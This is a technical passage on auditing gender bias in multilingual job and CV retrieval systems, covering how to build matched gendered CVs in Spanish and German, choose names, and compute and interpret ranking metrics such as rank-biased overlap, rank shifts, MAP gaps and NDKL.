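An auditor who replaces only the job titles gets "Profesora titulado", a mistake that few real applicants would make. If the score falls, the cause could be the new gender or the bad grammar. The line also has three masculine words describing the candidate, which weakens the signal that the auditor is trying to test. A program that turns every final "-o" into "-a" changes too many words, producing "he coordinada" and "equipa".

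A good check is to list every word that differs between the two versions and have a speaker of the language approve the list. Someone who has not seen the original can then convert the feminine version back to the masculine. If the result differs from the original, one of the two conversions contains an error.

German needs its own rules for changing gender. "Ein erfahrener Lehrer" (an experienced teacher) becomes "eine erfahrene Lehrerin", so the article, the adjective and the noun all change. But in "der Lehrer ist erfahren" (the teacher is experienced), the adjective stays the same for a woman. Some titles don't simply add "-in", such as "Kaufmann" (salesman), which becomes "Kauffrau".

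A neutral version of each CV can show whether the system favours one gendered form or marks down the other, but writing one takes some effort. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, the study of German CVs written by language models, uses preprocessing rules that turn "Beraterin" (female consultant) into "Berater". This hides a difference between the genders, which suited the study's purpose, but "Berater" is the masculine form. An auditor could instead use words such as "Lehrkraft" in German or "docente" in Spanish, which mean a teacher of either gender. However, these are different words, so a change in score could come from the vocabulary.

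### Full CVs

TalentCLEF's 2026 edition moved from job titles to whole CVs. Its organisers used synthetic CVs, which avoids exposing real applicants. According to the edition's *Description of the Corpus*, they generated the documents in English from data derived from real CVs and job descriptions, then reviewed them by hand. Experts labelled which candidates suited which vacancy. A language model translated everything into Spanish, and human reviewers checked that the content was equivalent. The test set has 40 vacancies and 476 CVs in each language. Since the Spanish CVs are translations of the English ones, an auditor can compare the two languages using the same candidates.

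For the gender test, Gasco and colleagues made paired versions of the records that differed only in gender-marked elements, such as names and job titles. They compared rankings for English vacancies with English CVs, English vacancies with Spanish CVs, and Spanish vacancies with Spanish CVs. They warn that a stable ranking shows that a system is robust to these changes, not that it is fair in general. They don't explain how they handled adjectives and participles, so an auditor who reuses the Spanish CVs should check a sample for lines where only some of the gendered words were changed.

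Changing names and titles together makes it hard to tell which one moved the ranking. It also complicates comparisons between languages. A Spanish CV may show gender in the name, in every job title and in a dozen adjectives, while a Turkish one may show it only in the name. A larger effect in Spanish could therefore mean that the model is more biased in Spanish or simply that the CV contains more gender signals. An auditor can separate these explanations by building three sets of pairs:

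- CVs in which only the name changes. In Spanish this requires wording that fits both genders, such as "docente" in place of "profesor".
- CVs without a name, in which only the job titles and the words that agree with them change.
- CVs in which everything changes, as it would for a real applicant.

The name-only pairs are the fairest basis for comparing languages, and the last set comes closest to what applicants experience.

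Even a careful swap leaves in place the kind of gendered wording that Parasurama and Sedoc found in real CVs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used 24,000 synthetic English-language profiles and trained classifiers to predict each candidate's gender from embeddings of a short biography, together with structured information such as education and experience. Across nine embedding models, accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5% with the original biographies, and still between 74.5% and 80.2% with names, pronouns and titles removed.

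If most of the original CVs came from men, the test would mainly compare men's CVs with the same CVs carrying women's names. It is better to start with equal numbers of CVs from women and men, swap in both directions and report the results for each direction separately.

Translation can also introduce differences. A translator working from English has to guess the gender at each word, so a male nurse may become "enfermera" in one line and "enfermero" in the next. If the man's and woman's versions are translated separately, the translator may also choose different words for the same skill. An auditor can avoid both problems by translating the CV once, having a Spanish speaker correct it and then making the other version from the corrected Spanish text.

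### Choosing names

A name should clearly signal gender in the country where the auditor is testing. "Andrea" is a woman's name in Spain and Germany but usually a man's name in Italy. In Spain, "María José" is a woman's name and "José María" is a man's, so a program that looks only for "María" would misclassify one of them. Official birth statistics give the best evidence, because they show how many boys and girls received each name.

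The name should also suit the candidate's age. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* gave every fictional applicant an age of 40 and took first names from frequency statistics for people born in 1985. It used 40 full names, ten for each combination of gender and German or Turkish origin, which reduces the risk that one unusual name skews the result. Each man shared his surname with a woman in the set, so the surname could not explain a difference within a pair. This matching needs adjusting for languages in which surnames have masculine and feminine forms, such as Polish, where Kowalski becomes Kowalska for a woman.

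Men's and women's names should also be about equally common. Common names appear far more often in an embedding model's training data, and the model may split a rare name into several meaningless pieces. If the women's names are rarer, the test mixes the effects of gender and rarity, which can reverse the apparent direction of a bias.

Lists of American names are little help in most other countries. For a Japanese test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used 60 CVs in the standard "rirekisho" format and 12 pairs of names, chosen by linguistic criteria for how they signal gender. Many Japanese women's names, for example, end in "-ko".

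Names usually reveal ethnic or national origin as well. Comparing "Thomas Müller" with "Ayşe Yılmaz" tests gender and origin at once, and a difference in score could come from either. The German study avoids this by including women and men in both origin groups. An auditor can then measure the gender gap separately for German and Turkish names and compare the two. An auditor who can test only one origin group should say so, because the result may not hold for applicants of other origins.

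Names are harder to choose when a test spans several languages. "Emily" on a Spanish CV suggests a foreigner, but if the auditor changes the name to "Lucía", the English and Spanish CVs differ in name as well as language. Names that are familiar in several countries, such as Daniel and Laura, are a reasonable compromise. Alternatively, the auditor can use local names and compare the size of the gender gap in each language rather than the raw scores.

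The test set should also include some pairs with two names of the same gender, such as Daniel and Javier, because any edit can change an embedding a little. If swapping one man's name for another moves a CV by three places on average, a three-place move after swapping a man's name for a woman's is not good evidence of gender bias.

### Having a language model write the variants

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, and every update of the matching system calls for another test. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe an automated alternative developed mostly at ManpowerGroup. The pipeline works as follows:

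1. A language model writes a set of base CVs for a vacancy, with no name, age, nationality or other personal characteristics. Some fit the job and some deliberately do not.
2. The model receives each base CV again and writes several variants. It has instructions to keep the skills and experience the same and add only the requested personal signals.
3. Another model translates every CV into the chosen language.
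4. The matching system ranks the CVs, and a program compares each variant with its baseline version.

Six base CVs and nine variants of each make 60 CVs. The set sensibly includes unqualified candidates, because a test with only qualified people would show whether the system wrongly demotes women but would miss a system that wrongly promotes unqualified men.

The team's worked example covers five vacancies, 100 base candidates and nine variants. Every variant raised the average match score slightly, by between 0.0013 and 0.0074, but candidates still moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a pool of 100. Depending on the variant, between 8% and 16% of those on the baseline top-ten shortlists lost their places. A variant describing an older woman with a disability produced the largest changes in both score and rank, and was the only one to exceed the team's warning threshold for changes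 in rank.

These figures provide very little evidence about gender bias. The paper describes the variants as changing one characteristic at a time, but none of the nine changes it lists involves gender alone. The baseline is a young man with a French name, no disability and a home close to work, so the variant with the largest changes altered gender, age and disability at once. Candidates moved by 4.3 places even in a variant that kept the man's gender and changed his commute, languages and disability status. The taxonomy also combines gender with North African origin in one category, as Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge.

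The findings on language have a similar problem. In this pipeline, "language signal" means the languages a candidate claims to speak (French only, French and English, or French and Arabic), not the language of the CV. Each variant that changed the claimed languages also changed something else, so the example can't isolate their effect. Even if it could, a higher score for speaking English would not necessarily be unfair, because English is a real qualification for many jobs. The pipeline also ranks structured English text, as ManpowerGroup's matching system does, so it cannot show how an embedding model treats "profesor" and "profesora".

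The ranking method may also hide bias. The program ranks each group of variants separately, so women's CVs are ranked only against other women's CVs. If the system took 0.01 off every woman's score, their order would stay the same. The penalty would show up in the average score but not in any of the rank-based measures. To test whether a woman would lose her place on a shortlist, an auditor should change one CV at a time and leave the other candidates' CVs unchanged.

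Yashwant and colleagues recognise that the language model might accidentally change a candidate's qualifications while adding the personal signals. Their proposed check compares the match scores of the baseline and the variant:

$$\Delta_{\text{qual}}=\lvert s(\text{variant},\text{job})-s(\text{baseline},\text{job})\rvert$$

But this is the same score difference that the audit uses to look for bias, so a large value could mean either that the model altered the qualifications or that the matching system is biased. It would be better to compare the text of the two CVs, which should be identical once the auditor has masked the approved gender words.

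This comparison matters because the language models in the German study wrote differently about men and women, even though each model received the same 30 job-matching profiles under all 40 names. Letting a model rewrite the whole CV for each gender is therefore risky. A safer method is to have the model list the words that need changing, have a speaker of the language approve the list, and use a simple program to make only those replacements.

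### Non-binary forms

Masculine and feminine versions don't cover everyone. Some Spanish and Portuguese speakers use "-e" endings, as in "abogade" for a lawyer. German writers may put a colon before the feminine ending, as in "Student:in". García-Sardiña and colleagues acknowledge that their test set leaves these forms out. Their template method can't produce them because the machine translators they used would turn "They are: {job_title}" into a plural that still has a stereotyped gender.

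For now, people who use these forms will probably have to write or at least check them. In the Spanish example, the adjectives would also have to change, to "titulade" and "organizade". The auditor also needs to decide what the form means in context. "Student:in" on a CV may be how a non-binary person describes themselves, but in a German job ad it usually addresses applicants of any gender. The two uses need separate tests, one that changes the CV and one that changes the ad.

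A lower score for "abogade" could reflect the word's rarity in the embedding model's training data. This would still disadvantage the applicant, so the auditor should report it, but the right fix depends on the cause. Adding a few CVs with an equally rare spelling that has nothing to do with gender would help show whether the gender signal or the word's rarity lowers the score.

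## Choosing and computing the metrics

Once the matched pairs are ready, the auditor runs both versions in each pair through the system and expresses the difference in the results as a number. Several metrics can do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Rank-biased overlap, the usual metric for job titles, also has two forms with very different scales.

The choice of metric depends partly on the direction of the search. Changing the gender of the query in job recommendation can reorder the entire list of jobs, while changing one CV in candidate search moves only that CV and leaves the others in the same order. So comparing whole lists works much better for job recommendation than for candidate search.

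### One lawyer, two lists of jobs

García-Sardiña and colleagues printed the 20 job titles that the base version of multilingual E5 ranked highest for "abogada" and for "abogado", the feminine and masculine Spanish words for a lawyer. Both queries searched the same masculine titles. They chose this pair because it had the lowest similarity score of all the Spanish pairs for that model, so it is a worst case. Ten titles appear in both lists:

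| Title | Meaning | Place for "abogada" | Place for "abogado" | In both lists from depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abogado | lawyer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| abogado adjunto | associate lawyer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| abogado de tribunales | court lawyer | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| abogado litigante | trial lawyer | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| abogado gerente | managing lawyer | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| ayudante del abogado de oficio | public defender's assistant | 13 | 10 | 13 |
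| abogado de derecho de familia | family lawyer | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| abogado senior | senior lawyer | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| abogado laboralista | employment lawyer | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| abogado externo | outside lawyer | 19 | 7 | 19 |

The last column shows the larger of each title's two ranks, because the auditor has to read that far down the lists to find the title in both.

The simplest metric is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of titles that appear in both lists by the number of distinct titles across the two. The two lists of 20 share ten titles and contain 30 distinct ones, so the IoU at 20 is 10/30, or 0.33. Their top ten entries share four titles and contain 16 distinct ones, so the IoU at 10 is 4/16, or 0.25. IoU is easy to explain to an employer and suits a shortlist of fixed length. But it ignores order, so two lists with the same ten titles in opposite orders have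 an IoU of 1.

Average overlap takes some account of order. At each depth $d$, the auditor counts the titles that appear in the first $d$ places of both lists and divides by $d$. For the lawyer lists, the first five depths give:

| Depth | Titles in both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The average of the five shares is 0.41. Continuing in the same way gives 0.42 at depth 10 and 0.45 at depth 20.

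### Rank-biased overlap

Average overlap gives every depth the same weight, although a recruiter or job seeker pays far more attention to the top of a list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives each depth less weight than the one before:

$$\text{RBO}(S,T,p)=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d,\qquad A_d=\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}$$

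Here $S$ and $T$ are the two rankings, $A_d$ is the share of titles that their top $d$ places have in common, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses. We can think of $p$ as the chance that a reader continues from each place to the next. The reader then looks at $1/(1-p)$ places on average, which is 10 when $p$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

With $p=0.9$, the first 20 depths of the lawyer lists contribute 0.37 to the RBO score, and the titles further down could add at most 0.12. If half of the titles continue to match, as they do at depth 20, the full score is about 0.43. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that RBO users normally report this kind of extrapolated estimate.

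The choice of $p$ can change the result greatly, and software defaults are not always suitable. *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a manual page for the search research toolkit PyTerrier, lists a default of 0.99. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) used 0.9 to compare top tens, a sensible value for a shortlist of that length. The table shows the share of the total weight that falls on the first depths. Its last row is for average overlap over 2,609 titles, the number that García-Sardiña and colleagues ranked for each Spanish query in the masculine test.

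| Metric | First 10 depths | First 20 depths |
|---|---|---|
| RBO with $p=0.9$ | 65% | 88% |
| RBO with $p=0.99$ | 10% | 18% |
| Average overlap over 2,609 titles | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Tied scores are another source of error. Ties can arise when two CVs have the same text, or when a system rounds its scores or merges several rankings. Many programs break ties by document number, which puts the tied items in the same order in both lists and makes the lists look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 77% of submissions to a series of web-search competitions and developed three ways to handle them. Their b-variant fits a gender test best because it treats neither ranking as the correct one. For the ordinary RBO calculation, using the software package from Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) is probably safer than writing new code, since Moffat is one of RBO's inventors.

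### Average overlap under the name of RBO

García-Sardiña and colleagues describe their metric as RBO and explain that it gives more weight to the top of the list. However, the equation they print has no $p$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}$$

This is average overlap. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes both metrics and distinguishes them by this weighting. García-Sardiña and colleagues also set $k$ to the length of the whole list, which changes what the scores mean.

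Suppose the system ranks the same $n$ titles in two completely random orders. Any title in the first $d$ places of one list has a chance of $d/n$ of being in the first $d$ places of the other, so the expected share at depth $d$ is $d/n$. The average over all depths is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\frac{d}{n}=\frac{n+1}{2n}\approx 0.5$$

The lowest possible score comes from reversing the list. The two lists then have no titles in common until the auditor passes the halfway point, after which they share $2d-n$ titles, or a proportion of $2-n/d$. For a long list, the average approaches

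$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(2-\frac{1}{x}\right)dx=1-\ln 2\approx 0.31$$

García-Sardiña and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for a list and its reverse. That is correct for lists of two or three titles, but with thousands of titles, two random orders score 0.5. A score of 0.91, about what E5-base received for Spanish, is therefore 82% of the way from random to identical. With true RBO at $p=0.9$, two random orders of 2,609 titles would score about 0.004, so 0.91 would mean something different.

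The lack of weighting matters even more, because the first 20 places determine only about 4.5% of average overlap over 2,609 titles, compared with about 97% of RBO at $p=0.9$. The 4.5% includes the effect of titles near the top counting at every greater depth too. The formula therefore does not support how García-Sardiña and colleagues interpret scores several points below 1 over such long lists, which they take as a sign that the order near the top has changed significantly.

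Suppose two rankings of 2,609 titles are identical except that one swaps the first 20 titles with the next 20. A person who reads only 20 results sees completely different jobs, yet average overlap is still 0.99, while RBO with $p=0.9$ falls to 0.07. Average overlap could also fall well below 1 purely because of changes in places 500 to 2,000, which nobody looks at. The average scores are therefore not good evidence of a change at the top, although the lawyer lists are.

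It is unclear which version TalentCLEF uses. In the 2025 overview, Gasco and colleagues cite Webber and colleagues and describe a metric weighted towards the top of the ranking, but neither this overview nor the 2026 one gives a formula or a value of $p$. All four researchers behind the job-title study also co-wrote both overviews, so the published scores may well be average overlap, but this is only an inference. TalentCLEF's *Codabench* page for participants mentions a public evaluation script on GitHub, which is the obvious place to check.

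The difference could be large. The lowest score Gasco and colleagues report for 2026 is 0.58, for a system that ranked Spanish CVs against English vacancies. If this is average overlap over all 476 CVs, the ranking after the gender switch was not much closer to the original than a random order would be. If it is RBO with $p=0.9$, the two rankings agreed on much of the top. An auditor comparing a new system with the published ones should recompute both from the rankings, and should always report the formula, $p$ and the list length.

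A system can also get a perfect score while giving poor results. One team in the 2025 edition, Ixa, translated every Spanish and German title into English and scored exactly 1, meaning that women and men got the same results. However, its mean average precision (MAP) was 0.171, about half that of the organisers' simple baseline.

### Who loses

Swapping the two lawyer lists would leave every metric so far unchanged, so none of them can show which gender is worse off. Reading the titles makes this much clearer. García-Sardiña and colleagues counted eight titles with words such as "associate", "assistant" or "intern" in the feminine query's top 20, and two in the masculine query's. The feminine list also included "urbanista", a town planner. A woman who entered the feminine form of her job title would see more junior jobs, which an overlap score of 0.45 doesn't reveal. An auditor can turn this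 into a metric by having someone label each title's seniority without knowing which query produced it.

In candidate search, overlap metrics can also miss harm to a single candidate. In the earlier example of the maths teacher, changing "profesor" to "profesora" moved one CV from place 10 to place 14 and off the shortlist. RBO with $p=0.9$ for the two rankings is still 0.988, close to the maximum of 1, because the other CVs kept their order. Changing every CV in the pool at once doesn't solve this, because a penalty that is the same for every woman leaves the ranking, and therefore RBO, unaffected.

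It is better to follow the CV itself. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, do this with invented freelancer profiles in five languages. They keep the competing profiles fixed, rank the feminine and masculine versions of one profile separately, and calculate the rank shift:

$$\Delta=\text{rank of the masculine version}-\text{rank of the feminine version}$$

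A lower rank number is better, so a negative shift means that the feminine version ranked worse. For the maths teacher, the shift is $10-14=-4$.

Suppose five CVs have shifts of −8, −4, −1, 0 and +2. The mean shift is −2.2, so the feminine versions rank about two places lower on average. The mean absolute shift, which ignores the signs, is 3. An auditor needs both, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the mean shift.

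The mean absolute shift has a weakness similar to that of average overlap, because most CVs rank far from the top for most vacancies. Jouanneau and colleagues report an average shift of 525 places for E5-base in French, but most of these moves were well below the places a recruiter would read. They therefore treat the figure as a measure of general sensitivity. One solution is to weight each place by the attention it is likely to receive. Abolghasemi uses a common logarithmic discount, which with base 2 gives place $r$ a weight of $1/\log_2(r+1)$. A fall from place 1 to 5 then lowers the weight by 0.61, a fall from 10 to 14 lowers it by 0.03, and a fall from 1,000 to 1,004 barely changes it. The discount is only a rough model of attention. It makes the teacher's fall from 10 to 14 look minor, although a recruiter who reads ten CVs would never see the application.

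For a shortlist, it is simpler to count who makes the cut. Jouanneau and colleagues use a version of IoU for this, which differs from the one for two lists of titles:

$$\text{IoU@}k=\frac{\text{CV–vacancy pairs with both versions in the top }k}{\text{CV–vacancy pairs with at least one version in the top }k}$$

If at least one of the male and female versions of a CV reaches the top ten in 40 cases, and both do in 30, the score is 0.75. In the other ten cases, gender decided whether the candidate made the shortlist. The auditor should also report how many of those ten missed the shortlist as a woman and how many as a man, because the score is the same whether the split is nine to one or five each. The counts should appear beside the score, since few CVs come near the top ten for any given vacancy and the score can depend on a handful of cases.

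### Rank-biserial correlation

Jouanneau and colleagues measure direction with the rank-biserial correlation (RBC). The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the rank shift for every pair and discard the zeros.
2. Put the remaining shifts in order of size, ignoring their signs, and number them from 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the numbers of the positive shifts to get $W^+$ and those of the negative shifts to get $W^-$.
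4. Calculate

$$\text{RBC}=\frac{W^+-W^-}{W^++W^-}$$

In the example with five CVs, the shift sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 are ranked 1 to 4. The only positive shift is +2, so $W^+$ is 2, while $W^-$ is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The RBC is $(2-8)/10=-0.6$. A score of −1 means that every shift favoured the masculine version, +1 means that every shift favoured the feminine version, and 0 means that $W^+$ and $W^-$ are equal.

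RBC uses only the order of the shifts' sizes, so one enormous shift cannot dominate the result. But it also doesn't show whether the shifts are large enough to matter. In English, where the two versions differed by only a few pronouns, E5-base had an RBC of −0.99, which looks like extreme bias against women, but profiles moved by only 0.41 places on average. In French, the medium-sized Arctic Embed model had an RBC of −0.03, although profiles moved by 162 places on average. That model was very sensitive to gender but didn't consistently favour either one. RBC should therefore always be reported with the size of the shifts.

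### The gap in ranking quality

The MAP gap compares how well the system works for each gender. The auditor calculates MAP once with the masculine versions and once with the feminine ones, then subtracts one score from the other. This requires labels showing which results are relevant, but it shows which gender gets better results and reflects whether a change made the results worse.

The grammatical gender of the job titles in the corpus can reverse the result, so testing with only one gender can mislead an auditor. With masculine Spanish titles in the corpus, E5-base had a MAP of 0.4845 for masculine queries and 0.4620 for feminine ones, a gap of 0.0225 in favour of men. With feminine titles, the scores were 0.4618 and 0.4727, a gap of 0.0109 in favour of women. The model probably scores titles somewhat higher when their word endings match those in the query.

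Averaging the two gaps gives 0.0058 in favour of men, but this assumes half the titles in the real corpus are feminine. If most job ads in the system use masculine forms, the first test is closer to what applicants experience. It is best to report both gaps, along with the share of masculine, feminine and neutral titles in the employer's own data.

Women and men can see different jobs even when the MAP gap is zero. For example, the feminine query could return relevant assistant posts and the masculine query relevant senior posts. TalentCLEF originally planned to judge bias by differences in performance between gender groups, and promised an award to the system that minimised them (*Evaluation info*, 2025). The results table in the 2025 overview instead shows average MAP and RBO, without separate MAP scores for masculine and feminine titles, so readers can't calculate the gap.

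### The make-up of a shortlist

Other metrics count the women and men the system shortlists, and they can give the opposite result from matched pairs. Abolghasemi compared BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, with three rerankers on English web passages. BM25's top-ten results had the least balanced mix of male and female terms. But its rankings changed the least when Abolghasemi swapped the gendered words and names throughout the collection, with an average RBO of 0.973 on one set of queries and 0.976 on another. The same can happen in recruitment, as in the earlier example of a system that shortlisted everyone qualified.

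Skew@k compares a group's share of the top $k$ with a target share, usually its share of the applicants:

$$\text{Skew}_g\text{@}k=\ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of group } g}$$

A skew of zero means the shares are equal, and a negative skew means the group has too few places. If 40% of the applicants are women and the top ten contains three women, the skew is $\ln(0.3/0.4)=-0.29$ for women and $\ln(0.7/0.6)=0.15$ for men. Dividing 0.3/0.4 by 0.7/0.6 gives 0.64, which is the selection-rate ratio, so for two groups Skew@k gives much the same information in a less familiar form. The skew for women also has no finite value when the top $k$ contains no women, which happens easily with short lists. An auditor who averages over many vacancies has to decide how to treat those cases, and leaving them out would hide the worst results.

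Skew@k depends on a single cut-off. Normalized discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence (NDKL) applies a similar comparison at every depth. With $P_i$ as the gender shares in the first $i$ places and $Q$ as the target shares, it is

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(P_i\,\|\,Q)}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{P(g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(i+1)$. The divergence $D$ is 0 when the shares match the target and grows as they move apart.

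Suppose two lists of four people each contain two women and two men, and the target is half and half. Skew@4 is 0 for both, but NDKL is 0.41 if the first list alternates between women and men, and 0.65 if the second puts both men first. Even the alternating list doesn't reach 0, because the first place has to go to one gender or the other. This makes NDKL hard to judge on its own for short lists, and it is more useful for comparing lists of the same length. It also doesn't show which gender is ranked higher, so a list with both women first would score 0.65 as well.

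*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 metrics for hiring tools and gives the range of NDKL as 0 to 1. With the formula above, that range is correct only when the target is half women and half men. If the target is 20% women, a list of only women scores $\log_2 5$, or 2.32. Some programs use natural logarithms in $D$, which makes every score about 31% lower. NDKL scores from different audits are therefore comparable only if the audits use the same target and logarithm base.

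### Testing the embeddings themselves

It is also possible to look for gender in the embeddings without ranking anything. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one group of words is closer to male terms and another is closer to female terms. For a word $w$, a set of male terms $A$ and a set of female terms $B$, the association is

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

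If "engineer" has an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the male terms and 0.58 with the female ones, its association is 0.04. The auditor then compares two sets of words, such as technical jobs $X$ and caring jobs $Y$:

$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

A positive result means the technical jobs are more strongly associated with the male terms. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the same calculation to sentences, such as "This is an engineer". *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) describes both tests and a variant that samples many embeddings of each word in context and reports a range of effect sizes. SEAT suits current embedding models better because developers train them on longer texts.

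Both tests are hard to use in languages with grammatical gender. "Ingeniero" is a masculine word for an engineer, so its embedding may be close to those of other masculine words for grammatical reasons alone. Replacing it with "ingeniería", the field of engineering, doesn't remove the problem, because that noun is feminine regardless of who does the work. Jouanneau and colleagues cite research showing that grammatical gender affects even the embeddings of words for objects. García-Sardiña and colleagues cite a study in which English methods for measuring gender bias did not work for German. An auditor can reduce the problem by averaging the embeddings of the masculine and feminine forms of each job title, but should not compare the resulting effect size directly with an English one.

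Gender leakage is how accurately a classifier can predict gender from an embedding. To measure it, the auditor embeds a set of CVs, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Both versions of a matched pair must be in the training set or both in the test set, or the classifier may see nearly the same CV in training and testing. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which Wilson and colleagues call sensitive AUC and which Parasurama and Sedoc used for the text of CVs. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the classifier identifies 85% of people correctly.

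### Do embedding tests predict biased rankings?

No published study seems to measure WEAT, SEAT or gender leakage across a range of embedding models and check whether the scores predict bias in CV or job rankings. Like Parasurama and Sedoc, Wilson and colleagues caution that leakage alone doesn't show an effect on hiring decisions.

Geometry shows why the link can be weak. Let $f$ and $m$ be the embeddings of the feminine and masculine versions of a CV, and $q$ that of the vacancy, all scaled to length 1. The difference between the two match scores is

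$$\cos(q,f)-\cos(q,m)=q\cdot(f-m)$$

Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, with $f=(0.8,\,0.6)$ for the feminine version and $m=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ for the masculine one. If every pair follows this pattern, a classifier can identify the gender perfectly from the sign of the second number. For a vacancy at $(1,\,0)$, both versions score 0.8 and the ranking is the same. For a vacancy at $(0.96,\,-0.28)$, the feminine version scores 0.60 and the masculine one 0.94. The bias therefore depends on the vacancy's embedding, even though the leakage is the same in both cases.

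Low leakage is more reassuring, but only if it holds for strong classifiers as well as simple ones. If an embedding contained no information about gender, a ranking based only on that embedding could not select women and men at systematically different rates. But a classifier might fail because it is too weak to find the information. Swapping a gender signal could also move each embedding in a different direction, so that individual candidates gain or lose places without leaving a pattern for the classifier to learn.

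Embedding tests are therefore most useful for finding the cause of a bias that a ranking test has already detected, or for comparing a model before and after a repair. They can't replace the ranking test. For candidate search, a reasonable minimum is the number of shortlist places lost in each direction, the signed and absolute rank shifts, and MAP. For job recommendation, a reasonable minimum is IoU at the number of jobs a person sees, RBO with a stated $p$, the MAP gap, and a comparison of seniority.

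| Question | Metric | What it requires | Does it show who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a woman and a man with the same job title see the same jobs? | IoU of the two lists, or RBO with a stated $p$ | Matched queries | No |
| Does changing gender cost a candidate a shortlist place? | IoU@k for matched CVs | Matched CVs and a cut-off | Only with counts for each direction |
| How far does a CV move? | Mean absolute rank shift | Matched CVs | No |
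| Which version usually ranks higher? | Mean rank shift and RBC | Matched CVs | Yes |
| Does the system work equally well for both genders? | MAP gap | Matched queries and relevance labels | Yes |
| Does the shortlist reflect the applicants? | Skew@k or the selection-rate ratio | Candidates' genders and a target | Yes |
| Does the whole ranking reflect them? | NDKL | Candidates' genders and a target | No |
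| Does the model associate certain jobs with men or women? | WEAT or SEAT | Lists of words or sentences | It shows associations, not losses |
| Can a classifier recover gender from a CV's embedding? | Gender leakage | CVs with known genders | No |

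## Judging whether a measured gap is real and large enough to matter

Almost any small edit to a CV or job title can change a ranking, so a difference between the results for the female and male versions is not by itself evidence of gender bias. An auditor has to compare that difference with the changes caused by other small edits. The difference may also come from only a few CVs, or be too small to affect who gets an interview.

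### Control swaps

The simplest control is the set of same-gender name pairs described earlier, scored with the same metric. Suppose the average rank-biased overlap (RBO) is $G$ for swaps that change the gender and $C$ for swaps that don't. The part that gender can explain is

$$C-G$$

If $G$ is 0.79 and $C$ is 0.80, gender adds almost nothing to the ordinary movement. If $G$ is still 0.79 but $C$ is 0.97, gender accounts for most of the total movement.

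In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this control on four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, using English CVs and job ads. They counted how many CVs dropped out of the top 5, 10 or 100 when only the first name changed. On their 525 synthetic CVs, changing the gender of the name pushed out 31.8% on average, but swapping in a similarly common name of the same gender and race had a very similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 72.8% of CVs out of the top five in Mistral's model.

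Without the control, an auditor would have concluded that gender determines nearly a third of shortlist places. Most of the changes to the shortlist seem to come from a general sensitivity to small edits. Part of the effect is statistical. A CV reaches the top five partly because its current wording happens to score well, so almost any edit is more likely to lower its score than to raise it.

This doesn't show that the models are unbiased, because the direction of the movement matters as well as its size. In Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's pushed 63.3% of CVs out of the top five, while changing women's names to men's pushed out only 27.9%. If the model treated the two sets of names alike, those figures should be close. In the other three models, changing women's names to men's pushed out the larger share.

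Suppose control swaps move CVs three places, up as often as down, and gender swaps also move them three places, but always down for the woman. The mean absolute shift is 3 in both cases, so $C-G$ or any similar comparison of sizes would show no difference. The mean signed shift is 0 for the controls and −3 for gender, so an auditor should compare both absolute and signed shifts.

Job titles are harder to test, because no same-gender edit exactly matches the change from "abogado" to "abogada". One option is to compare it with a switch to a synonym such as "letrado", another masculine word for a lawyer. This is a strict comparison, because a synonym changes more of the word than a new ending does and may differ slightly in meaning. A typing error is a less strict one. If the feminine ending moves the ranking more than a synonym does, the evidence for a gender effect is strong. If it moves the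 ranking less, the auditor can still check whether the feminine query consistently returns more junior jobs.

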